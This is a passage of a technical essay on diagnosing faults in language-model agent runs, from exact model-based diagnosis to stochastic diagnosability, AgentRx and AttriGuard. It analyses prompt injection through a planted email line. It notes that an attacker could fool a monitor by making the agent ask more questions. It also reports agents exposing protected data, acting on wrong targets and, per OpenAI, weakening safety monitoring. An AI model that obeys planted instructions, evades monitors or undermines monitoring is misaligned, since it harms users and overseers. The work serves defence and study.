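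### Logging the values between components

The monitor could find the faulty part in the payment example if it also had the amount that R read and the account that S chose. If each value is either the right one or the wrong one from the example, there are four combinations.

| Amount read | Account chosen | Conflicts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,800 | 72 | {S} | {S} |
| £8,400 | 19 | {R}, {H} | {R, H} |
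| £4,800 | 19 | {S}, {H} | {S, H} |
| £8,400 | 72 | {R}, {S} | {R, S} |

Each row has one diagnosis, because each prediction now depends on a single component. For instance, if S chose 19 and the order contains 72, H is faulty whatever the other components did.

The last two rows contain diagnoses that were not on the original list. Reiter proves that this can happen and limits which new diagnoses can appear. If every current diagnosis predicts whether a measurement will have a given outcome, then any new diagnosis consists of one that the measurement has just ruled out plus at least one more component. Here {S, H} and {R, S} both extend {S}. So a monitor that assumes a single fault can safely cross off candidates as values come in, but one that allows for several faults has to check whether a rejected candidate should return with another component added.

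### Choosing what to check next

Sometimes each extra value takes work to get, such as opening an archived message or asking the customer a question. De Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement by how much they expect it to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

They first give each component a probability of being faulty and assume that faults are independent. To get a candidate's probability, they multiply the fault probabilities of its members by the probabilities that the other components are normal. If all four components are faulty in 1% of runs, {S} is 99 times as likely as {R, H}. But suppose the reader is faulty in 5% of runs and a newly installed handoff in 20%, while the others stay at 1%. Then {R, H} becomes slightly more likely than {S}, at 57% to 43%, even though it requires two faults. The independence assumption is also doubtful for agents, since one fault can make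 another more likely.

The uncertainty over the candidates is their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If every candidate predicts a value for the quantity x, the expected entropy after measuring x is

$$H_e(x) = H + \sum_k p(x = v_k)\,\log p(x = v_k)$$

where the vₖ are the possible values. The sum is never positive, and the best measurement is the one that makes it most negative. In practice, this means measuring the quantity whose predicted values are most evenly balanced. With the 57–43 split, the amount read is a good choice, because {S} predicts £4,800 and {R, H} predicts £8,400. If the bank transfer were not yet in the log, checking it would be of no use for separating these two, as both predict that it matches the order.

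For a chain of four equally failure-prone inverters with a correct input and a wrong output, the rule gives the midpoint as the best place to measure. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is just after that one. By the same logic, a person looking for one bad step in a chain of 40 needs to check at most six intermediate results, provided they can tell whether each one is right.

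Probabilities can also favour the wrong component until enough measurements have been taken. De Kleer and Williams tried their program on a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, in which one multiplier's result was too low by two and one adder's was too high by two. The errors cancelled at one of the circuit's two outputs. After three measurements, the program gave a probability of 94% to a fault in the other adder, which was working correctly, so a monitor that stopped at 90% confidence would have picked the wrong component. Two more measurements corrected this and brought the probability of the true pair of faults to 97%.

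The theory assumes that a technician can probe a circuit at any time without disturbing it. But once an agent run has finished, any value that nobody recorded is lost, and running the agent again may produce a different one. Someone therefore has to decide before the run which fields to record for all the failures that might occur, which is harder than choosing the next measurement for one failure.

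### Faults that come and go

De Kleer and Williams exclude components that fail intermittently. Their method therefore suits the mismatch in how two components count accounts, which is present in every run, but not a reader that gets one invoice wrong and the next one right.

*A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) handles both cases while the system is running. LOLA is a language for writing monitors that represents every quantity as a stream with one value per time step. The framework adds the rules for how normal components behave as an assumption that always holds, and gives each component a hidden stream that is true whenever the component is abnormal. A solver then finds the combinations of normal and abnormal components that fit the observations so far, even if some sensor readings are noisy or missing.

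The user can assume that each component's state stays the same over the last k steps, so that a single diagnosis has to fit all of them. The user can also let states change between steps, in which case the diagnosis includes times, such as "the reader at step 2 and the handoff at step 5". This is much slower, because each pair of component and time counts as a separate component. On a circuit with six components, diagnosis with fixed states took at most 0.8 seconds per step with k = 31. For one of the planted faults, the version with times took up to 8.7 seconds at k = 5 and 136 seconds at k = 12. In a second circuit, where errors could travel from one step to later ones, Hipler and colleagues could guarantee finding the planted fault only if it had begun within the last k steps. A monitor would therefore need a large k to diagnose an agent that reads a bad document at step 3 and pays the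 wrong account at step 40.

When a fault is the same in every run, evidence from several runs can be combined. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) does this for C programs, treating each statement as a component and each failing test as an observation. In one example, a short program should print the largest of three numbers, but all three of its conditions are wrong. BugAssist, an older tool, diagnoses each failing test separately and favours the most frequent explanation. It identifies the statement that reads the input and the last print statement as faulty. Another tool, SNIPER, finds the three faulty conditions but also returns 1,296 other sets of statements. The paper's own tool, CFaults, puts all the failing tests into one formula, so it returns only minimal diagnoses that explain every test.

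BugAssist's wrong answer shows the problem with assuming that an abnormal component may do anything. A faulty input statement could have delivered any numbers, so it could explain almost any output. Similarly, a fault in the component that reads an agent's documents could explain almost anything the agent produces. C programs at least have exact rules for what each statement should do, which a solver can use to make predictions, but a language-model planner usually has only a page of instructions in English.

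### AgentRx: letting a language model write the rules

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, keep the idea of comparing a run with a description of correct behaviour, but have a language model write the description. Their tool, AgentRx, looks for the first failure from which the agent does not recover, and gives its step and its category. It works as follows:

1. It converts the log into a common format, so that the same method can handle different agents.
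2. A language model writes constraints. Some come from the formats of the tools and from any written policy, and apply to the whole run. Others come from the task and the steps so far, and the model adds these as the run proceeds.
3. AgentRx checks each constraint at the steps where it applies. A short program checks what can be computed, and a language model checks the rest. Every violation goes into a list with its step number and the evidence.
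4. A language model acting as judge reads the task, the run and the violations, and picks one step and one category. It can also use a checklist of questions about each category. The judge may override the violations, or answer "inconclusive".

In one run, a shopping assistant looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx had written a constraint that counted the available options in the tool's output and compared that count with the assistant's. The counts differed, and the violation pointed to the step where the assistant had miscounted.

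To test the tool, Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours. They sorted the decisive failures into nine categories: not following instructions or the plan, inventing information, making an invalid tool call, misreading a tool's output, planning for the wrong goal, an under-specified request, a request that no tool supports, a block by a safety or access rule, and a system failure. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement).

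The table compares AgentRx with the same judge, GPT-5, working without the constraints or the checklist.

| Runs | Number | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct category, judge alone | Correct category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (simulated shop) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
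| Mixed runs from older datasets | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over an earlier method in finding the step. The gain over the plain judge is between 2 and 13 percentage points, and even that is slightly inflated because the AgentRx figures are the best of several configurations tried on the same runs. On Flash, the checklist alone, without any violations, gave the best result for the step. Flash runs are also short, with a median of three steps, which makes the right step easier to pick. The evidence for the constraints themselves is strongest on τ-bench, which has a written policy to draw them from, and on the mixed runs.

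### How AgentRx differs from exact diagnosis

A violation in AgentRx belongs to a step, whereas a conflict is a set of components that together led to a wrong prediction. In the payment example, AgentRx might flag the order because its payee differs from the request. The conflict {S, H} is more informative because it implicates the planner and the handoff but not the reader. Exact diagnosis also returns every minimal explanation that fits, so a monitor can detect when there are two and abstain. The judge in AgentRx has to pick one explanation or give up.

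However, exact diagnosis is very sensitive to false alarms. De Kleer and Williams show that missing a conflict does little harm, because it leaves extra candidates on the list but never removes the true one. A false conflict does much more harm because it can remove the true candidate. If a faulty check flagged T in the payment example, every diagnosis would have to include T, which would rule out both {S} and {R, H}. Constraints written by a language model will sometimes be wrong, so it makes sense that AgentRx treats violations as evidence the judge can reject.

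Real violations can mislead the judge as well. In one Magentic-One run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. AgentRx reported the triggered guardrail as the failure, although the decisive failure was the invented download. In exact diagnosis, a model of how the steps depend on each other would help trace the later problem to the earlier one. AgentRx relies on the judge to infer this connection from the text.

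### The method on the three payment causes

A composition error is easy to diagnose in the example only because we listed the handoff as a component. Suppose we had listed only R, S and T, and described each accurately. The descriptions would include that the planner counts accounts from one and the payer counts from zero. Together they would correctly predict a payment to 72, so the monitor would find no contradiction. Reiter acknowledges a similar limit with "bridge faults", accidental connections between parts of a circuit, because his theory needs a complete list of components in advance. Each join between an agent's components therefore needs its own entry in the list and its own rule, such as "both sides mean the same account".

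AgentRx's checklist puts handoff failures in the same category as misread tool outputs, so even a judge that always chose the right category could not tell the two apart.

With an injected instruction, the log shows that the request named 19 and the planner chose 72, so the diagnosis is {S}. This is correct but incomplete, because the diagnosis would be the same if the planner had made the mistake without a planted email. AgentRx has no category for planted instructions. We could add the retrieved mail as a component M, which is normal if it contains no instructions to the planner, and require S to choose correctly only when M is normal. The conflict then becomes {S, M}. If the log shows a planted line, M is abnormal and {M} is the minimal diagnosis. This diagnosis leaves out the planner only because it is minimal, and it may be wrong, since the planner might have ignored the line and made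 its own mistake. A diagnosis only has to be consistent with the log. To find out whether the payment would have been right without the email, we would have to run the agent again.

An unclear request is the hardest case because the agent's behaviour may not contradict the description of correct behaviour. If the request doesn't specify an account, the planner's rule can only require one of Halden's accounts, and account 72 is one of them. Every component has then done what its description requires. Reiter proves that the only diagnosis in this case is the empty set, commenting that "there is no reason to conjecture a faulty component".

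The results from AgentRx fit this explanation. Under-specified requests account for 13 of the 39 τ-bench failures, more than any other category. In one, the customer wanted a black lamp and the shop sold several. Barke and colleagues tested the tool with and without the violations, and in three passes over the runs, neither version labelled any under-specified request correctly. They don't test why, but the detail missing from the request is also missing from the material that the constraints come from. In a sample check that they print, the model also has to count unclear evidence as a pass, which reduces false alarms but may hide this kind of failure.

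### Treating a requirement as a component

Adding a complaint from the company to the observations doesn't help. If no rule connects the payment to what the company wanted, the complaint contradicts nothing. If we add the strict rule that every payment must be the one the company wanted, the description contradicts the observations whichever components we assume are faulty, so there is no diagnosis.

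De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting, which assumes the description is correct and looks for a fault in the device, from forming a scientific theory, which takes the device as given and corrects the description. An unclear request is closer to the second case. Their method can handle both because any assumption can count as a component, including a step in an argument.

So let us add a component Q for the request, with this rule:

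```
Q normal:  any payment that satisfies the request is acceptable to the company
```

In the run with the unclear request, the payment to 72 satisfies the request, but the company complains that the payment is not acceptable. This gives the conflict {Q} and the diagnosis {Q}, so the request is at fault. When the request names 19, a payment to 72 does not satisfy it. The rule for Q then does not apply to the payment, and the planner and the handoff are still the suspected parts.

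The conflict still appears only after a complaint, which is too late to stop the payment, and the complaint could be wrong, for example if the company changed its mind afterwards. Q also covers every gap in the request, so the diagnosis {Q} doesn't show which detail was missing. We could use separate components for the account, amount, currency and date, but each added component doubles the number of sets that might be diagnoses. Going from four components to eight raises that number from 16 to 256, and a detail that nobody thought to list would still have no component.

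## What changes when the agent behaves randomly and no exact model of it exists?

The exact theory of diagnosability requires a written model with finitely many states, a complete list of faults, and a monitor that names a fault only when it is certain. An agent built on a language model meets none of these conditions fully. Its state includes all the text the language model has read so far. If that text can run to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) and each token is one of 100,000, there are 10^500,000 possible texts, which is a finite number but too many for anyone to work out what the language model would do after each one. The list of faults is never complete. Certainty is also hard to reach, because the same request can lead to different actions on different days, and a healthy run may produce a suspicious record by chance.

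The software around the language model fits the theory much better than the language model itself does. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, whose model accurately reflects the implementation, from black-box systems, which we can only observe. Grey-box systems fall in between. In the payment agent, an engineer can describe the mail software and the payment component exactly, while the planner is close to a black box.

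### Almost certain instead of certain

Suppose the payment agent processes invoices all day, and its fault is that the planner counts accounts from one while the payment component counts them from zero. Whenever the planner chooses the last account on a supplier's list, the payment component looks up an account that doesn't exist and returns an error. Suppose this happens in a fifth of payments and nothing else causes that error.

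The mismatch is undiagnosable under the exact definition because the agent could go on forever without choosing a last account. But the chance of 21 payments in a row without an error is 0.8²¹, or less than 1%, so it seems wrong to call the fault undiagnosable because of a run that almost never happens.

Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, therefore gave each step a probability and defined two weaker properties, A-diagnosability and AA-diagnosability. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, restate both. For a single kind of fault, a system is A-diagnosable if

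$$(\forall \varepsilon > 0)\,(\exists N)\,(\forall s \text{ ending in the fault})\,(\forall n \ge N)\;\; \Pr\big(D \text{ fails for } st \;\big|\; |t| = n\big) < \varepsilon$$

where D is the earlier condition that every possible run with the same record contains the fault. However small a risk ε we choose, there is a waiting time after which the fault stays hidden with a probability below ε. In the example, N is 21 payments for a risk of 1%. The monitor may have to wait, but when it does report the fault, it is still certain. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows that the mean and standard deviation of the delay are easy to calculate for the part of a system that is diagnosable. Here they are 5 payments and about 4.5.

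AA-diagnosability also lets the monitor report a fault without being certain. It replaces D with the condition that the probability of a fault, given the record, is above some level α, and the system has to meet this condition for every α below 1. *Fault Diagnosis in Probabilistic Systems* (Haddad, 2016) gives an example in which half of all runs begin with a hidden fault. At each step, a healthy run produces the signal *a* with probability ¾ and *b* with probability ¼, and a faulty run does the reverse. Any sequence of signals could come from either kind of run, so the monitor is never certain. But the probability that the run is healthy is ¾ after *a*, ½ after *ab*, ¼ after *abb* and 1/10 after *abbb*. In the long run, a faulty run almost surely contains more *b*'s than *a*'s, and the probability of a fault gets arbitrarily close to 1.

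For the planner's own decisions, AA-diagnosability is the more realistic of the two. A language model assigns some probability to nearly any text, so its output will rarely rule out a cause completely.

The same framework can handle log entries that are sometimes wrong. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia considered nuclear facilities, where a sensor may miss an event or report a different one. In their example, a sensor reports one event correctly 80% of the time, reports it as another event 10% of the time and misses it 10% of the time. They move these errors into the model of the system and then treat the sensor as reliable. An engineer who knows the error rates of a fallible judge, such as one that checks the request for missing details, could do the same with the judge's log entries.

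### Testing the weaker properties

Weaker properties are harder to test. In the invoice example, the paired-copy test would report the mismatch as undiagnosable because of the runs in which the planner never chooses a last account, even though those runs have probability zero. A correct test for A-diagnosability must track every fault-free state that the record still allows, as the diagnoser does. The system fails the test if a faulty run can enter a part of the model that it can never leave and in which some fault-free state always remains possible.

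Chen and Kumar published a polynomial-time test for stochastic diagnosability in 2013. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014), in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, found an error in it and proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like opacity. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrected the 2013 algorithms. The problem is harder for a system described as several interacting modules, which is how an engineer would naturally describe an agent. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) proves that this version is EXPSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory.

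The results for AA-diagnosability seem to conflict. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* gives a polynomial-time test, while Keroglou and Hadjicostis (2019) prove that verifying AA-diagnosability in probabilistic finite automata is PSPACE-hard. Both can be right only if they use different definitions or if polynomial time is as powerful as polynomial memory, which few researchers expect. The definitions may well differ. In the formula Thorsley and colleagues print, a single waiting time N has to work for every history that ends in a fault, whereas the polynomial-time result lets the waiting time depend on the run.

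*Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* also proves that a more practical question is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every finite model, whether a monitor can eventually catch almost every fault while keeping the probability that any given fault report is wrong below a set level.

### The best possible guess from a finished record

These properties describe what happens as the record grows without limit, but an agent's run may end after 40 steps. A monitor's practical usefulness depends on how well it can identify the cause from the record available by then.

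Take two causes, U (an unclear request) and I (an injected instruction), and suppose that each is behind half of the failures. Let P_U and P_I be the probabilities of the possible records under each cause. The *total variation distance* between them, TV, is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of records E:

$$TV = \max_E \,|P_U(E) - P_I(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_U(x) - P_I(x)|$$

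Any monitor that always answers U or I amounts to a choice of E, the records for which it answers U. It is right when the cause is U and the record is in E, or when the cause is I and the record is outside E. Its accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P_U(E) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P_I(E)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_U(E) - P_I(E)\big)$$

The difference in the last bracket can't exceed TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Chen and Kiefer (2014) point out in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* that the difference reaches this maximum when E is the set of records that are at least as likely under the first cause as under the second. The best monitor is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss when TV is 0 and always right when TV is 1.

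For an invented example, suppose that the log shows only whether the agent asked the user a clarifying question before the wrong payment. It did so in 30% of the runs with cause U and 5% of the runs with cause I. (The question didn't prevent the failure, perhaps because it was about the payment date.)

| Record | Probability under U | Probability under I | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| question | 30% | 5% | U |
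| no question | 70% | 95% | I |

The total variation distance (TV) is 0.25, so the best possible accuracy is 62.5%. This is the average of two very different rates, since the monitor is right in 95% of the runs with an injected instruction but in only 30% of those with an unclear request.

More runs help if they share a cause. Suppose ten failed runs started from the same request and mailbox, and are independent given the cause. The best rule is to answer U if the agent asked a question in at least two runs, and I otherwise. That rule is right 85.1% of the time under U and 91.4% under I, or about 88% on average. With thirty runs, the best accuracy is about 98%.

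However, someone has to know that the runs share a cause, and the runs can easily fail to be independent. If the agent's software always picks the model's most likely output and the input never changes, the ten records may be identical, in which case the limit is still 62.5%.

Chen and Kiefer study the same problem for an observer who knows two users and sees a single trace from one of them. They prove that checking whether the distance is exactly 0 or exactly 1 takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. Some of the difficulty comes from the infinite traces in their models. For records of limited length, the formula is a finite sum, though it may have too many terms to compute.

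### Removing fields from the log

Removing a field cannot raise the limit. Suppose a program deletes some fields, so that several full records become the same short record. Any set of short records corresponds to the set of all full records that the program would shorten to one of its members. These two sets are equally probable under U, and also under I. Every rule for the short log therefore has an equivalent rule for the full log, so the best rule for the full log is at least as good as the best rule for the short one.

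Removing a field may also leave the accuracy limit unchanged. Suppose the mail software writes the entry `outside_line` in 80% of the runs with an injected instruction and never in the runs with an unclear request. A monitor that answers I when the entry is there and U when it isn't is 90% accurate. Adding the clarifying question to this log doesn't change the best answer for any record, so the limit is 90% with or without the question. Removing `outside_line` and keeping only the question lowers it to 62.5%.

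The same argument applies when a language model summarizes a trace before the monitor reads it. If the summarizer has no other evidence about the run, the limit can only stay the same or fall. A real monitor performs below the limit and can be distracted by irrelevant text, so a summary may still improve its results by helping it use the evidence better.

### When one cause is more common

The formula (1 + TV)/2 applies only when the two causes are equally likely. If U causes a share π of the failures, the best monitor compares πP_U(x) with (1 − π)P_I(x) for each record x and picks the cause with the larger value.

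Suppose that nine failures in ten come from unclear requests. A single run without a question is slight evidence for I, but the probability of U is still 87%. The best monitor therefore answers U whatever the record contains. Its 90% accuracy looks much better than 62.5%, but it never identifies an injected instruction. With this log, a single record can change the best answer only when U accounts for between 14% and 58% of failures.

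With ten runs that share a cause, the best rule is to report an injected instruction only if the agent asked no questions in any of them. Accuracy rises to 93.4%, and the monitor now finds 60% of the injected instructions. When it reports one, it is right 70% of the time.

A security team might accept many more false reports to catch the other 40%, since a missed attack can do more harm than an unnecessary check of the mailbox. A monitor that may abstain could instead answer only when it is at least 95% sure. It would then report U after two or more questions, abstain in the other 23% of cases and never report I. So a published accuracy is hard to interpret unless we also know how common each cause was in the test and how often the monitor abstained.

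### Models that are only roughly right

All of these calculations need a model, and any model of an agent will be approximate. Whether a result holds for the real agent depends on which way the model is wrong.

If the model contains every run the agent can produce, labels the faults correctly, and is diagnosable under the exact definition, then the agent is also diagnosable, with the same delay. This is because every run in the model that matches the record of a faulty run also contains the fault, and the agent's runs are all in the model. The result holds even if the model also contains runs the agent can't produce. But if the model omits some of the agent's runs, the finding can be false, because an omitted run may be fault-free and still match the record of a faulty run. The earlier result for planted emails failed in this way once the model included a planner that reads the planted line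 and ignores it.

| Model | It is diagnosable | It is undiagnosable |
|---|---|---|
| contains every real run, and perhaps others | so is the agent | the agent may still be diagnosable |
| contains only real runs, and perhaps not all | the agent may still be undiagnosable | so is the agent |

The top right cell is the problem that Bollig describes for grey-box models, which may include runs that never happen in reality.

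An engineer can make the model of the agent safe by letting the planner do anything. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, similarly prove that a controller blocks unsafe tool calls whatever the language model proposes. Their proof extends to the running system only under certain assumptions, such as that the model used in the proof tracks the system faithfully. Letting the planner do anything makes diagnosis harder, because such a planner can produce almost any record without a fault. The monitor can then be certain only of facts that ordinary software records, such as the arrival of a planted line.

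The guarantee does not extend to A-diagnosability. In the invoice example, a model that gives the planner a small chance of choosing a supplier's last account is A-diagnosable, because the error eventually appears. But if the real planner never chooses a last account, the error never appears, even though the model contains every real run.

The other way to get a model is to learn one from traces. A typical method arranges the recorded runs in a tree that branches wherever they differ. It then merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways and counts how often each branch occurs, which produces an automaton with probabilities. Gu and Zhu mention ProbGuard, a tool that monitors agents with a learned model of this kind.

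Merging usually adds runs to a learned model that the agent can't produce, and the model may also omit behaviour that was absent from the sample. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. For an agent that makes 10,000 payments a month, that could mean 30 cases a month that the model treats as impossible.

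Labeling the runs is also difficult because the log doesn't record the faults. Somebody has to plant them deliberately or diagnose the runs by hand, as Barke and colleagues did. If the labeler overlooks a planted email and writes "unclear request", the model trained on that label will repeat the mistake.

Errors in the probabilities have a more gradual effect. If the estimated P_U and P_I are each within 0.05 of the truth in total variation, the estimated distance between them is off by at most 0.1. In the example with one run, the true limit would then be between 57.5% and 67.5%. This assumes that the true probabilities don't change, which is doubtful for injected instructions. An attacker who knows about the monitor could add a line that makes the agent ask more questions, and if that raised the rate under I to 30%, the true distance would be zero.

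### Faults that nobody listed

An unlisted fault is one kind of omitted behaviour. For example, if an update to the mail software makes it write `outside_line` after some ordinary invoices, a monitor that treats this entry as proof of a planted email will wrongly report I with complete confidence.

Suppose we add a fourth kind of fault, "other", to the model. If "other" can produce any record, every record of U, I or C also matches a run with only an "other" fault, so none of the three is diagnosable. To be certain of anything, we have to assume some limit on what unlisted faults can do. For example, we could assume that they can change any of the planner's decisions but not what the mail software writes. `outside_line` then proves again that a planted line arrived, if the assumption about the mail software is true.

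A monitor that uses probabilities can abstain when a record is very unusual under every listed cause. Suppose a record has a probability of 0.1% under U and 0.001% under I. A monitor that includes only these two causes, with equal odds, gives U a probability of 99%, because U explains the record much better than I does, although neither explains it well. Now suppose that 5% of failures have some other cause, that U and I split the remaining 95% equally, and that 10% of the other failures would produce this record. The probability of "other" is then 91%, and U falls to 9%. The 5% and 10% are guesses, since nobody has data on faults that nobody has thought of, but the monitor can abstain without them.

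That check doesn't catch an unlisted fault whose record looks ordinary. If the supplier's details in the company's database are out of date, the agent may pay the wrong account without asking a question, and "no question" is the usual record under both U and I. A monitor that can output only U or I will be wrong in every such case. If a fifth of failures have unlisted causes and the rest are split equally between U and I, the monitor's best accuracy with ten runs falls from 88% to about 71%.

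## Can a monitor tell an unclear request from an injected instruction?

In the Halden cases with an unclear request (U) and an injected instruction (I), the planner chose account 72 instead of 19, and the records differ only in the text that the planner read. If the log holds the full request and the email with its sender, there are four possibilities:

| | Ordinary email | Email with a planted line |
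|---|---|---|
| Request names 19 | the planner's own mistake | I, or the planner's own mistake |
| Request names no account | U | U, I or both |

A run with only an unclear request and a run with only a planted line now have different records. But when the email contains a planted line, the monitor also has to determine whether that line influenced the payment.

The company's standing rules can also change the diagnosis. Suppose the planner is required to use the account from the last payment, which was 19, when a request names no account. The short request is then complete, and paying 72 is the planner's mistake. But if the company lets suppliers change their account by email, the planner was following company rules when it acted on the line in the email, and the fault is in the rule. The log needs a copy of the rules that applied during the run, because someone may have edited them since.

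### What unclear requests do to a run

For each task in AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues wrote a complete request and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. One task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the request asks for a suitable summary of the file, and when it is missing, the request gives only the file's location and some restrictions. For a sales report, the complete request tells the agent which data to trust. The version with ambiguous context mentions only "available" sources, and the version with missing context also leaves out how to submit the report. In a scheduling task, the complete request forbids access to protected profiles. The version with an ambiguous constraint forbids access only to clearly secret material, and the version with a missing constraint forbids nothing.

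An evaluation program checked every run against the complete request, including requirements that the agent never received.

| Request | Completed the task | Kept to the intended constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
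| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing details hurt the agents' performance more than ambiguous ones did. For goals, this was partly because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that if someone had answered, 36.6% of runs with a missing goal would have succeeded, compared with 31.6% of runs with an ambiguous goal. The estimate assumes that an agent that gets an answer does as well as one that had the complete request from the start.

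Some gaps in a request led to characteristic agent behavior. Huang and colleagues measured this for one combination of model and framework, GLM-5.3 in Codex. When the goal was missing, 71.7% of runs lacked a final action. When the context was ambiguous, 75.3% called distracting sources, and when a constraint was missing, 95.0% exposed sensitive data. All three rates were below 4% when the request was complete.

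Other marks barely distinguish one gap from another. The agent made calls that served a different goal in 72.8% of runs with an ambiguous goal and 67.9% of runs with missing context. If the two gaps were equally common, a monitor with only this mark could tell them apart at most about 52% of the time.

Exposed sensitive data is the clearest sign, but also the hardest for a monitor to use. The evaluation program had information about which data the agent should have left alone, but in the runs with a missing constraint, neither the request nor the tool descriptions contained that warning. A monitor with only the agent's information would have no rule to check. Even if it had the rule, a planted instruction to open the same profile would produce the same sign. AM-Bench has no runs with planted instructions, so it can't show how often the two causes would look alike.

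The scheduling request with the missing constraint also includes an invitation to use any validation material that seems useful, so an agent that opens the protected material has arguably followed its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and the company had no satisfying explanation.

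### Guessing the target

The Halden request is unclear about its target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) measures what agents do with such requests. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 requests that vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how far a mistake could spread. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across each task's requests, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

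The study tested five combinations of model and agent software, with no human approving individual actions. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the combination, it changed a wrong object or did more than the task required.

How clearly the request identified the target mattered most. When the request identified a unique object, the agent hit a wrong target in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", the rate was 75.1%. If the two kinds of request were equally common among runs in which the agent acted, 89% of the wrong targets would follow a request with a vague target and 11% would follow a request with a unique target, although some requests in the second group were vague about the action.

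An agent choosing the wrong target is good evidence that the request was unclear rather than that the agent made a mistake, at least in a system with no attackers. It is much weaker evidence against a planted instruction, because one can also send an agent to the wrong target.

Agents in these tests asked clarifying questions more often as the target became less clear, so a question may be a better sign of an unclear request. But the rate also depends heavily on the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of all runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% in OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. A monitor calibrated on one agent could therefore greatly overestimate how strongly the lack of a question from another agent suggests that the request was clear.

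Counting the objects that fit both the request and the rules would be more reliable. In the Halden case, two accounts fit the request in U and one fits it in I. The monitor can count them even if the planner did not detect that there was a choice, as long as the log includes the list of accounts the lookup returned.

### Gaps that do no harm

Even a real gap in the request may be unrelated to the failure. Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) removed details from complete requests and ran agents several times on each shortened version. They called a missing detail outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably succeeded anyway.

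For one set of office tasks, Pu and colleagues made 233 shortened requests and set aside 18 that had become different but valid tasks. Of the remaining 215, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign, so in about a third of cases agents succeeded at least once without the missing detail. The researchers had chosen to remove details that seemed important and hard to guess, so the share is probably higher for the details people leave out of everyday requests.

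Suppose a request has a harmless omission, but the run fails because of an instruction planted in an email. A monitor that checks the request first and stops at the first defect would attribute the failure to the omission. The company would then add a field to its request form and leave the email in the mailbox.

### Testing what drove a tool call

A monitor could test directly whether outside text influenced a tool call by checking whether the agent would have made the same call if the text had been less able to direct it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *action-level causal attribution*. A tool call is "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It is "observation-driven" if it depends on untrusted tool outputs influencing the agent more than the task warrants.

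They measure this influence by the *control effect* of the tool outputs on a call c at step t:

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here p is the probability that the agent makes the call with the real tool outputs, and p⁽⁰⁾ is the probability with outputs that keep their information but can't steer the agent. Suppose that in case I the planner pays account 72 with 90% probability, and that this would fall to 5% if the planted line could no longer act as a command. The control effect is then log(90/5), or about 2.9. In case U, the planner might choose account 72 half the time with either version of the ordinary email, so the control effect is zero.

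In practice, companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities, and no one can remove exactly the steering part of a text. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison before every tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call as usual.
2. A second model rewrites the tool outputs. By default it turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "Pay account 72 instead" might become "The text states that the payment should go to account 72".
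3. The agent's model receives the user's task, the agent's real past actions and the rewritten outputs, and proposes its next calls again. Keeping the past actions prevents small differences in planning from building up over the run.
4. If the same call appears again with the same values, it goes ahead. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool appears with different values, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.
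5. A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning to continue with the original task.
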